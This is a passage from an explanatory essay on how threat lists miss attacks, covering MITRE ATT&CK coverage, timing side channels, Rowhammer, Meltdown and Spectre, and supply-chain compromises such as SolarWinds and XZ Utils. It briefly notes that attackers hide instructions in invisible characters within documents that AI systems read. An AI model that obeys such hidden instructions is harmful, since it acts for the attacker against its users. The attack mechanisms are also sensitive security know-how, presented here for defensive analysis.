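Most of the first group are old entries with new names and numbers. The entry on disabling Windows event logs still cites a test written in 2021 under its previous number. The new entry on social engineering groups phishing and telephone fraud, which were already in the catalogue.

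The five recent entries were also added late. The one on AI services covers attackers who use a chatbot to research their targets, and its oldest source is a Microsoft report from February 2024, 26 months before the release. The entry on fake audio and video cites a Europol report from 2022. The entry on hiding code in invisible characters has the most recent sources, which begin in January 2025. Some attackers use such characters to hide instructions in documents that AI systems read. The first four entries are the AI-related ones, but the three on content also cover letters forged by hand, so AI has partly made an old practice easier.

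A larger share of the additions in version 20 probably describes new behaviour. MITRE says the main change is wider coverage of recent activity, including "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", and mentions no new Enterprise platform or reorganisation. Even if all nine net additions describe behaviour that attackers adopted recently, they make up about 1% of the matrix.

The catalogue also tracks the programs attackers use. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the number documented for Enterprise rose 7%, from 784 to 842, while techniques and sub-techniques together rose 2%. Most of the new programs evidently do things the catalogue already describes.

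### How few entries account for most sightings

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has twice collected sightings of ATT&CK techniques from organisations that monitor computers. The first study covered about 6 million sightings between April 2019 and July 2021. Fifteen techniques, fewer than a tenth of those listed at the time, made up 90% of the sightings.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sightings Ecosystem v2.0.0* (2024) has a new list of the fifteen techniques that monitoring tools record most often. Running commands through a built-in interpreter, such as Windows PowerShell, is first, followed by disguising files and downloading further tools to the victim's machine. Encrypting data for ransom is eleventh, and spreading through USB sticks and other removable media is twelfth. These techniques are very broad, and almost any intruder has to run commands. Because the list is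 ranked by frequency, a rare technique that let the intruder in counts for less than a common one used afterwards.

Cyentia checked version 12 of the ATT&CK matrix against 22 public sources, including reports from incident-response firms. Of the 193 techniques, 36% appeared in none of the sources, and only 23% appeared in five or more. Of the 401 sub-techniques, 85% appeared in none.

The 85% partly reflects gaps in reporting, so it is not the share of entries that attackers never use. Only 13 of the 22 sources reported sub-techniques at all. Coverage was worst for what attackers do outside the victim's network, such as preparing their own servers, where the victim's sensors can't detect them. Incident responders and firms that run security for others reported two to three times as many techniques as the other types of source, since they often reconstruct a whole attack.

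In 2026 the AI company Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned from its Claude models for malicious activity. The users had asked for help with all 14 tactics listed at the time and, by Anthropic's count, 482 different sub-techniques. The Enterprise matrix has never had that many sub-techniques, so the figure probably includes techniques or entries from another matrix. Asking for help with a technique doesn't prove that someone carried it out, but attackers seem interested in much more of the catalogue than the threat reports suggest.

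### How stale a copied list becomes

A company that copied version 12 in October 2022 and never updated it would now lack a net 112 entries, or 16% of the current matrix. A year-old copy of version 18 would lack a net 15, or 2%. Some of the missing entries concern products the company may not own.

Other changes affect only labels. Elastic, which sells software for detecting intruders, published *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* to help customers reassign rules they had written under the old Defense Evasion tactic. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025) offers a tool for the same kind of upkeep, built with Microsoft, Citigroup and others, that shows what changed between any two versions.

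The current version also lacks some techniques that attackers are already using. If techniques enter at a steady rate after a steady delay, the number missing equals the rate multiplied by the delay. Version 19's five recent entries and all nine of version 20's net additions make about 14 a year. With a delay of one to two years, in line with the examples above, roughly 14 to 28 techniques would be missing, or 2% to 4% of the matrix. On these figures, the intruders whom defenders catch and write about don't often invent new kinds of behaviour, which weakens the second premise of the argument from hackers to AI.

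Like the breach data, the estimate leaves out every technique that nobody will ever detect or report. If attackers devised another 14 techniques a year and kept them all secret, the real gap would widen by 14 every year, but the catalogue's growth rate would not change.

A defence can also go stale while the ATT&CK entry stays the same. Intruders often want to know how a machine is connected to the network, which ATT&CK lists as a technique. Strom and colleagues point out that a company might watch for ipconfig, the usual Windows program for this, and consider the technique covered, but an attacker can get the same details from a PowerShell command the company isn't watching. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* include a case study of the same problem, based on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid gaps in what the Windows detection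 rules could catch.

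## Hardware side effects from timing attacks to Spectre

MITRE's rules exclude attacks that have worked only in a laboratory, but laboratories have produced the clearest examples of attacks missing from every defender's list. *AI safety mindset* (Yudkowsky et al.) illustrates the simplest kind with a story about a password. A builder writes a short program that performs a dangerous action only when it receives the right password, and otherwise replies "Nope". The builder proves mathematically that, if the chip works as advertised, nobody can trigger the action without the password or get any other reply to a wrong one. The machine stands in a fortress behind twelve locks, with its own power supply and a single network cable. The password has 20 random characters, and bodyguards surround the one person who knows it.

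A cryptographer can still extract the password over the cable. The program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. The builder's proof covered the content of the replies but not their timing. Some proofs about real software have the same gap.

A 20-character password drawn from the 95 symbols on a standard keyboard has 95^20 possible values, or about 3.6 × 10^39. An attacker who can learn the characters one at a time needs at most 95 guesses for each, or 1,900 in all. Random delays hide the timing difference in any single reply, so the attacker repeats each guess and averages the replies. Averaging n replies divides the noise by √n. In an invented example, a correct character adds 100 nanoseconds and replies vary randomly by about 1,000. Averaging 10,000 replies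 cuts the noise to 10 nanoseconds, which is low enough to pick out the right character. The attack then takes at most 19 million tries, or a little over five hours at a thousand a second.

Limiting the machine to one try per second would stretch the attack to about 220 days. Making every rejection take the same time would fix the flaw completely.

### Lampson's list of leaks

A side channel leaks information through a system's physical behaviour, such as its timing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages were blocked, the program could encode the data in the bill it sends, or alternate between calculating and reading from disk so that another program on the same machine could pick up the signal by watching how fast the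 system ran. Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and the effect on the system's speed as a "covert" one, meaning that nobody intended it for communication.

Lampson's proposal for a trustworthy system depended on listing the possible leaks. He wrote that "it is necessary to enumerate them all and then to block each one", but conceded in the next sentence that there would probably be no rigorous way to find them all. His own examples were all the leaks he had been able to think of.

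He also proposed that the customer, not the confined program, should determine everything that goes into either kind of channel. This rule doesn't require knowing how a signal would travel. To enforce it, the system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity, and Lampson expected the overhead to be high.

### Finding keys with a clock

Lampson's leaks required a program written to send a message. In December 1995 the cryptographer Paul Kocher told a mailing list that programs without that purpose leak too. He wrote that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages, and that quite a few existing products were potentially at risk (Kocher 1995, in *Announce*).

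Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) gives the full account. To use a private key in RSA or Diffie-Hellman, two widely used methods of encryption and key exchange, a computer multiplies very large numbers hundreds of times. The simplest program works through the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication wherever the bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers. An attacker who knows the messages can guess the next piece of the key, calculate how long that step would have taken for each message, and subtract the result from the measured totals. The remaining times vary less from message to message if the guess was right, and more if it was wrong.

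The effect is small. Kocher's test calculation had 127 relevant steps, so if the variance of one step is v, a right first guess leaves a variance of 126v and a wrong one leaves 128v. With only 250 timings per comparison, Kocher could tell a right guess from a wrong one in about 88% of trials. The odds improve as the attacker learns more of the key, and the attacker can detect an early mistake because later steps stop matching.

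Kocher's readers already knew that timing could leak data, but they might have assumed that an unintended leak would reveal very little, such as how many of the key's bits were 1. Diffie and Hellman had published their method in 1976, so software could have been leaking whole keys through timing for up to nineteen years.

Adding random delays is a poor repair, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings are enough when times vary by 10 milliseconds, raising the variation to a full second makes the attack need

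(1,000 / 10)² × 1,000 = 10 million timings,

and every operation would take several seconds longer on average. Kocher's better answer was "blinding", which multiplies each message by a secret random number before the calculation and removes its effect afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which numbers the computer is working on and cannot predict the times. Blinding adds four multiplications to the 352 or so in Kocher's test, a little over 1%.

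Many programmers ignored the warning or thought it didn't apply to them. *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) reported that people commonly believed a web server's many other tasks would mask any timing differences, and that the usual fast versions of RSA were immune. Brumley and Boneh disproved both beliefs by attacking OpenSSL, the encryption software in many web servers. OpenSSL took different shortcuts depending on whether the number it received was just below or just above one of the two secret primes behind the key. Response times therefore showed which side a number fell on, so the attackers could home in on the prime as in a game of higher or lower.

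About 1.4 million queries over two hours recovered a 1,024-bit key. The attack also worked against a web server half a mile away, behind three routers. OpenSSL already offered blinding, but it was off by default, and the standard module for the Apache web server didn't switch it on. Blinding reduced speed by 2% to 10%.

Testing would not have reliably exposed the problem. When Brumley and Boneh added six instructions that do nothing to their test program, the timing difference for one bit of the key changed sign. Software that passes a timing test can therefore fail after an unrelated patch. In response, developers turned blinding on by default in OpenSSL and several other libraries.

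### Changing memory by reading it

The Rowhammer attack alters data instead of leaking it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge drains away, so the computer refreshes every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it changes the voltage along the row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose their charge and their bits flip.

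Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, induced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, from all three major manufacturers. As few as 139,000 openings of a row between refreshes were enough. A row can open about once every 50 nanoseconds, or 1.28 million times between refreshes, so 139,000 openings take about 11% of the available time. Ordinary programs rarely open a row that often, because the processor keeps recently used data in its cache, a small, fast memory, and rereads it from there. Kim and colleagues' program cleared the data from the cache after every read and needed no special privileges.

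Operating systems keep programs apart on the assumption that reading one memory address never changes the data at another. That assumption had only recently become false, because manufacturers had packed memory cells closer together to make memory cheaper. In the tests reported in *RowHammer* (2016), the earliest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable.

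DRAM manufacturers knew that memory cells could disturb each other. Kim and colleagues trace that knowledge back to the first commercial DRAM chip, and note that manufacturers isolated cells and tested for such errors before sale. Intel filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012. But manufacturers had treated the fault as a reliability problem, and chips reached the market in which a program looking for it could trigger it at will.

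The repair that Kim and colleagues proposed is cheap. Each time a row opens, the computer occasionally refreshes its neighbours, with a small probability. Suppose that probability is one in a thousand for each neighbour. The chance that a given neighbour goes without a refresh through 139,000 openings is

0.999^139,000 ≈ 10^−60,

and refreshing two neighbours at that rate adds only about 0.2% to the number of openings.

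### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks that exploit the way processors save time. Fetching data from main memory takes around 200 clock cycles, compared with about five from the nearest cache. While they wait, processors run later instructions early, often by predicting what the program will do next, and discard the results if they aren't needed. But the data those instructions fetched stays in the cache, so later reads of it are faster. Kocher's 1996 paper had mentioned cache hits as one cause of timing differences.

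Meltdown is an attack that reads the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything on the machine. Operating systems placed the kernel's memory inside every program's address space to make switching between the two faster, and relied on the processor to block programs from reading it. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) found that many Intel processors blocked these reads only after they had fetched the forbidden value and begun calculating with it. An attacker can make the next step access a memory location that depends on the value, then time memory accesses to find which location is in the cache, and so learn the value. The attack read up to 503 kilobytes a second, enough to copy 16 gigabytes in just under nine hours.

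Lipp and colleagues showed the Meltdown flaw in Intel designs going back to 2010. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' question-and-answer page, lists nearly every Intel processor since 1995 as potentially affected.

The repair, KAISER, had already been published in 2017. It removes almost all of the kernel from each program's address space. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that KAISER was meant to stop attackers from finding out where the kernel sat in memory. It happened to block Meltdown too, because a program can't read what isn't in its address space. Programs run slower without the shared arrangement, especially those that often call on the operating system.

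Spectre makes a correct program leak its secrets. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that receives an item number, checks that the number is within the length of a list, and then fetches the item. While the processor waits for the length to arrive, it predicts from past requests that the check will pass. If the number is out of range, the processor briefly fetches some of the program's private memory and uses it in the next step. It then discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache that reveal the private data. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Intel, AMD and ARM processors.

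Processor designers had assumed that work discarded after a wrong guess had no consequences for security, and software developers had assumed that processors faithfully carry out a program's safety checks. Both assumptions had been false ever since processors began combining guessing with caches, though Kocher and colleagues don't say when that was. One repair is a barrier instruction, which can stop the processor from running ahead, but placing one after every check would severely slow most programs.

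### New classes and omitted ones

Whether each attack was a new class or an omitted one depends on the closest earlier publication.

| Attack | Closest earlier public description | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Kocher's timing attack | Lampson in 1973, on programs that signal deliberately through system performance | New class, narrowly |
| Attack on web servers | Kocher in 1996 | Omitted class |
| Rowhammer | Disturbance errors, as a reliability fault | New class |
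| Meltdown | Fogh (2017), in *Negative Result*, five months before disclosure | New class until then |
| Spectre | Attacks on shared caches, and the same post by Fogh | New class until then |

Each "new" in the table is open to challenge. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim, who both worked on the 2014 study, call Rowhammer "perhaps the first" circuit-level failure to become a widespread security vulnerability, which is a good reason for the grade. Spectre is harder to place. *Spectre Attacks*, a 2019 conference talk by Kocher, Horn and colleagues, describes it as a combination of two known things. Cryptographers had long known that they could extract secrets by making a device miscalculate, usually with physical equipment, and side channels were also well known. A processor that guesses wrong is miscalculating on its own, and nobody had publicly connected the two.

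Several hints preceded Spectre. *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (Sibert, Porras and Lindell, 1995) warned that hardware protection got less scrutiny than software. Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* (2005) showed that one program could spy on another through a shared cache. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) found no effective way to clear the branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next, between programs on recent Intel processors.

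Anders Fogh came closest to Meltdown in July 2017, when he tried to read kernel memory by the method the attack later used. He failed because his processor supplied a zero in place of the kernel data. But he found that processors kept executing instructions speculatively after violating the isolation between user programs and the kernel, and that the discarded work left traces in the cache. He published the negative result and wrote that he seemed to have opened a Pandora's box.

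Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, had already reported the flaws to chipmakers on 1 June 2017. The discoverers' page credits three independent teams with Meltdown and two people with Spectre, and *Speculose* (2018) describes related work that another group had submitted to a conference in October 2017. So many discoveries within about a year suggest that any expert who looked in the right place could have found the flaws. Yet they had gone unreported for up to two decades, while it was the job of thousands of engineers to understand these chips.

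A defender could have listed "leaks through system performance" at any time after 1973, and by 1993 some had. The US government's guide to such leaks, part of the National Computer Security Center's *Rainbow Books*, had an appendix of timing channels. Meltdown and Spectre are only new instances of a class that broad. But the entry wouldn't have led anyone to examine the work that a processor throws away, which nobody had thought of doing.

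The broad entry was still useful to anyone willing to pay for a defence against everything it covered. In 1992 *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* argued for building secure systems from processors that each handle information at only one level of secrecy. Kocher and colleagues consider the main danger from Spectre to be an attacker who can run code on the victim's processor. A system built on the 1992 advice would have shut out most such attackers 26 years before anyone described Spectre, but it would have needed many more machines. Cloud providers instead rent the same processor to several customers because it is cheap.

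These cases support the second premise of the argument from hackers to AI better than the breach data do. Skilled people looking for ways to break into some of the most closely studied machines in the world found mechanisms that no published list contained. But they were researchers who reported what they found, and it isn't known how many criminals or spies had found the same flaws. The discoverers of Meltdown and Spectre said they didn't know whether anyone had used either one in a real attack, and that the attacks leave no trace in ordinary logs.

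### What the patches closed

Blinding protected RSA against timing attacks fairly broadly, because it denies the attacker knowledge that every such attack needs. Kocher cautioned that it did not guarantee safety, since a maliciously designed program could still leak information.

The repairs for Spectre were narrower, and Kocher and colleagues called them stop-gap measures. They expected that almost any observable effect of discarded work could leak secrets, including the time a multiplication takes or traffic on the way to memory, so fixing the cache alone would not be enough. The discoverers said on their page only that software patches could prevent "specific known exploits". In a May 2019 talk, Kocher and colleagues listed nine related attacks, with "more to come".

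Much of the repair work also consisted of making lists. The talk mocks the advice to programmers as telling them to insert slow barrier instructions wherever something could go wrong and nowhere else, then blaming them when they miss a place. The underlying problem is that processor manuals don't guarantee that one program's data will stay secret from another. A developer who tests a program on every chip now on sale still can't be sure it will be safe on the next one.

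Meltdown should have been easier to fix, since KAISER removed the target instead of blocking a method of attack. The protection was strong but incomplete, because a small part of the kernel has to remain visible for programs to call it. *Bypassing KPTI Using The Speculative Behavior Of The SWAPGS Instruction* (2019) describes a way around the Linux and Windows versions of the repair. Intel built protection into its newer chips, but researchers found that data could still leak through the buffer that holds values on their way to memory.

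MIT's 2025 *Meltdown FAQ* for students says that effective defences exist for many specific classes of attack. But defending against the whole family of attacks would require chipmakers to guarantee what a processor will never reveal, or customers to stop sharing processors with strangers.

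## Attacks through trusted channels from Stuxnet to XZ Utils

Spectre worked because programmers relied on the processor to respect a safety check. Organisations similarly rely on software updates, contractors and the volunteers who write free software. These are trusted channels, meaning routes into a system that defenders treat as safe. Attackers used such channels in three operations that came to light in 2010, 2020 and 2024. In all three, the attackers also had valid digital signatures, which Shostack lists as a usual defence against spoofing and tampering.

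### Stuxnet and the isolated plant

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its makers wrote it to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* (fourth revision, February 2011) identifies the target as a set of programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery in pipelines, power plants and similar places. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, which usually have no connection to the internet and often none to the plant's own network. That isolation does not protect the plant from harmful code that someone carries in by hand.

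Symantec speculates that a contractor or an insider may have carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive, knowingly or not. The evidence about where the worm started is firmer, because every copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers struck in three waves between June 2009 and May 2010. At one organisation, somebody plugged the same infected drive into three computers on one day.

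Inside an organisation, the worm spread over the local network, on removable drives, and in the project files that engineers share when they program controllers. An earlier version, which Symantec describes in *Stuxnet 0.5*, spread only in those project files. The attackers built the whole sabotage routine into the worm, so it needed no outside instructions once it reached an isolated machine.

Stuxnet used four Windows zero-days, which are expensive, so having four in one program suggests a rich sponsor. But two of them had surfaced before. A criminal program was already using one in November 2008, although nobody identified the flaw until 2010. The security magazine *Hakin9* printed details of the other in April 2009, and Microsoft patched it 17 months later. Stuxnet also used a fifth flaw that was two years old.

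Stuxnet also exploited two other trust assumptions. Windows components that carry a known company's signature attract little suspicion, so the attackers signed theirs with certificates stolen from two hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. Verisign revoked the Realtek certificate on 16 July 2010, and the next day the security company ESET found a new component with JMicron's signature. The plant's engineers also trusted that they could check a controller by reading back its program. Stuxnet altered that program and hid the changes, so a check would have shown nothing wrong.

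VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010, about a year after the earliest known sample. By late September it had reached roughly 100,000 computers, about 60% of them in Iran. Symantec attributes the spread to the aggressive copying that the attackers needed to find the right machine, and thinks they had probably finished their first attack before anyone noticed the worm.

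### SolarWinds and the signed update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Customers assumed that an update signed by the company contained what its programmers had written.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published five months after the discovery, the intruders had arrived by January 2019. SolarWinds never established how they got in. It suspects a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing or a deceptive message, and rules out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. In October 2019 the attackers tested whether they could alter Orion. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025), a study of 106 reports on three major attacks, explains that they inserted empty code to see whether developers would notice. In February 2020 they began inserting a real backdoor,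 or hidden way in, and SolarWinds distributed the altered versions from March to June.

The attackers hid a program on SolarWinds's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished product. When a build of Orion began, the program inserted malicious code, and SolarWinds then signed the result. The attackers left the stored source code unchanged, so reading every line of it would not have revealed the malicious code.

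Most of the customers who received the backdoor never heard from the attackers.

| Orion customers | Number |
|---|---|
| Notified by SolarWinds | About 33,000 |
| Downloaded an altered version | Up to 18,000 |
| Hacked through it | Fewer than 100 |

At most about one download in 180 therefore led to a break-in. SolarWinds estimated the last figure from a sample of internet address lookups. The company has an interest in a low number, but it says US government estimates agree.

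The small number of victims also helped the attackers stay hidden. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks, then disguised its traffic, and the attackers followed up only on the victims they chose. These included the US Treasury and Commerce departments, and the spying lasted almost nine months, as Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the operation in December 2020. The attackers had taken sensitive tools from its network, according to Krebs on Security (2020). The United States has officially blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to SecurityWeek. Russia denied involvement.

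### XZ Utils and the helpful contributor

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to help. The dates come mainly from *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), which reconstructs the operation from the project's code history, mailing list and GitHub records.

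| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan proposes a first, trivial change |
| May and June 2022 | Little-known accounts press Collin to appoint more maintainers |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan sets up the project's new home on GitHub and makes a release |
| June 2023 | Another little-known account adds a feature that the backdoor will later use |
| 22 January 2024 | Jia Tan makes the first malicious change |
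| 24 February 2024 | Version 5.6.0 comes out with the backdoor |
| 9 March 2024 | Version 5.6.1 conceals errors that the backdoor was causing |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund warns the Linux distributions Debian and Red Hat |

When pressured in 2022, Collin replied that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan would have a bigger role in future. Jia Tan took under fourteen months to gain the power to publish releases, then waited more than a year to misuse it. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes in the whole period were malicious. Most of the rest were translations and documentation, which build a reputation and attract little scrutiny.

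Other organisations then came to trust Jia Tan. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan became the project's contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for testing open-source software. Jia Tan later asked OSS-Fuzz not to test the feature the backdoor needed. Google's automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a recognised maintainer.

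Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that extracted it was only in the release archive, a package of source code that Jia Tan assembled by hand. Programmers often add files to such archives, so a difference from the repository wasn't suspicious in itself. The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils, but several distributions had modified it to report its status to a Linux component that does. On an affected server, whoever held the attackers' secret key could run commands without logging in.

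Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor because logins on his test machines were using too much computing power. A tool had also reported memory errors. He made the discovery public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). A login attempt that used to fail in 0.3 seconds now took 0.8, he reported, because the backdoor was slowly searching the computer's memory. He added that he was not a security researcher.

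This was 33 days after the first bad release. The altered versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anybody used the backdoor. If the backdoor's search routine had been faster, the backdoor might have reached the next stable versions. Lins and colleagues conclude that the security community has to assume that other backdoors this sophisticated are already in use.

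### How new the three attacks were

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), had described the central trick of the SolarWinds attack. He imagined tampering with a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. When the tampered compiler compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in. When it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds code to make the copy do the same. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and later versions will still contain it. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his conclusion: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

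Thompson credited the idea to an earlier Air Force evaluation of the Multics operating system. Attackers had also used it before 2019. *Ken Thompson*, a blog post by jpluimers (2016), notes that malware subverted the compilers of Delphi, a programming tool, in 2009. The SolarWinds attackers placed their program beside the compiler instead of inside it, and it didn't copy itself into later versions of the compiler. But it broke the same assumption, that a finished program matches its source code. The attack belonged to a class that threat models had omitted.

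XZ Utils is harder to classify. Przymus and Durieux call it "a new breed of supply chain attack" because the attacker manipulated a project's management as well as its code. Yet in 2018 a stranger had offered to take over event-stream, a JavaScript package with a tired volunteer maintainer, and then added code that stole cryptocurrency. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that event-stream had 1.5 million downloads a week. The XZ attacker was far more patient and hid the code much better, but the basic method had been public for six years, so this attack also belonged to a known class that threat models had omitted.

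As a rough check, Hamer and colleagues matched every reported step of the SolarWinds and XZ attacks to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and found 94 of its techniques in SolarWinds and 35 in XZ. For XZ, they had to create new entries for the pressure on Collin, the maintainer, and for the backdoor's arrival while he was taking a break from the internet. Nearly everything else was already in the catalogue, although some of those entries may have been written after the attacks they describe.

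Stuxnet combined different grades of novelty. The flaws it exploited were new instances of known classes, and viruses had been spreading on disks for decades. Symantec calls it the first rootkit (software that conceals an intruder's changes) for industrial controllers, but rootkits for ordinary computers already existed. Whether a rootkit for controllers counts as a new class depends on how broadly the class is defined, and the distinction would have made no practical difference to a plant engineer who had considered only faults and accidents.

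### Missing ideas and missing budgets

Defenders had plenty of warning about the general danger. The memo that introduced STRIDE listed harm from trusted software in 1999, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on supply-chain risk, Special Publication 800-161, in 2015.

Hamer and colleagues tested how well published guidance covers the attacks. They started from a list of 73 tasks that Williams and colleagues had merged from ten sets of recommendations, and asked which tasks would counter the attackers' techniques. They found 37 relevant tasks for SolarWinds, of which the ten sets together included 34, or 92%, and 29 for XZ, of which the sets included 26. The current version of the 2015 guidance covers 68% of the relevant tasks for SolarWinds and 69% for XZ. The three tasks missing from all ten sets were funding for open-source projects, automatic scanning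 of development systems, and partnerships for responding to attacks. Experts had already recommended all three elsewhere, so Hamer and colleagues conclude that these were not gaps in knowledge.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence of what defenders knew. Several of the ten sets date from after 2020 and were partly a response to SolarWinds. Also, a task that counters one technique might not have stopped the attack.

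SolarWinds's response to the attack is better evidence that cost mattered. Within five months it was building its software in three separate environments, with different staff credentials for each, and comparing the results. An attacker would now have to tamper with all three in the same way. Anyone who had taken Thompson's lecture seriously could have proposed this before the attack, but it triples some of the work, and before 2020 few customers would have paid extra for it. In its account, the company doesn't mention whether anyone had suggested it earlier.

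Many large companies depended on XZ Utils, but none of them paid anyone to find out who Jia Tan was. The possibility of a malicious maintainer also seems to have been missing from the threat models people used. A reader commenting on the discovery at LWN, a Linux news site, wrote that "we need to adjust our threat models to include potentially malicious maintainers". *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), which covers a July 2025 meeting of US government practitioners, reports that malicious contributions had become a frequent topic since XZ.

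Adding "malicious maintainer" to a threat list is easy, but acting on it is hard because, as Przymus and Durieux point out, Jia Tan's conduct was often indistinguishable from that of a skilled enthusiast. A project that treats every such person as a suspect will lose the volunteers it needs. So the defenders had access to the idea, but in most cases they had not applied it to their own systems, and doing so would have had serious drawbacks. For the argument from hackers to AI, these cases show that real threat lists can fail against skilled attackers, but not that nobody could have written a better list.

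### Package registries in 2025 and 2026

Programmers usually use ready-made packages from public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, and an update to one package can reach thousands of products within hours. The number of malicious open-source packages detected each year rose from 929 in 2020 to 459,070 in 2024, according to figures that Hamer and colleagues cite. Better detection probably explains part of the rise.

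Most of the large recent cases began with a stolen account. In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected 796 npm packages that together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the worm stole credentials, used them to spread, and was set to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions.

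In early August the problem returned on a larger scale. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, traced malware in hundreds of packages to one compromised GitHub account. A day later, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* described what is apparently the same outbreak. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reported that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for the surge in attacks on open-source software and warned that generative AI was helping to disguise the malware.

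Attacks of this kind continued through the autumn. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes a September attack that targeted developers' passwords and keys. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a November campaign in which some of the malware fetched its next stage through Ethereum, a public blockchain. In December, eight PyPI packages used other Python packages as keys to unlock hidden malware, according to The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026).

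These attacks mostly repeat a known pattern. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 cases since 2018 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages, and worms are older still. The recent attacks differ in that one stolen account leads automatically to hundreds of others, and the attackers vary the hiding places. By 2025, anyone in charge of a software project should have had the theft of a publishing account on their list of threats, so the recent cases are new instances of a known threat.

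### Whether the new defences would have worked

Defenders have promoted three measures in particular since 2020. Reproducible builds let several people compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs. Signed provenance is a tamper-evident record of which automated system produced a release. A software bill of materials lists every package in a product.

| Defence | Stuxnet | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
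|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | Failed: stolen certificates | Failed: the vendor signed the update | Failed: the attacker could sign releases |
| Reproducible builds | No help | Probably, with an independent rebuild | Only with a rebuild from the public repository |
| Signed provenance | No help | Little help | Perhaps a warning sign |
| Component list | No help | Faster clean-up | Faster clean-up |

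The SolarWinds attack is the strongest argument for reproducible builds. The attackers added their code during the build and left the source code clean, so a second build on an uncompromised machine would have produced a different program. Customers couldn't have compared the two because the source code is private, but SolarWinds could have, and it now makes a similar check by running three parallel builds.

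Experts disagree about whether reproducible builds could have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor. Lins and colleagues note that reproducibility doesn't help when the source archive is bad, since everyone who builds from it gets the same backdoor. Malka (2025) is more optimistic in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. A companion paper, *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), proposes rebuilding a suspect package from an independently obtained archive and checking that the two programs match.

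Both can be right because they mean different comparisons. Malka's would catch a script that exists only in the hand-made archive, but only if the script runs. According to Freund, the XZ script acted only during builds of Debian-style or Red Hat-style packages. NixOS is a different kind of Linux, so the two programs would presumably have matched there. The check would have had to run on the systems the attacker was targeting.

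Lins and colleagues examined about 61 packages that popular Debian server software depended on in April 2024. Only ten came straight from the archives that the code-hosting site generates automatically. The researchers couldn't determine where the code for nine others came from, and the rest used separate archives of the kind that hid the XZ script.

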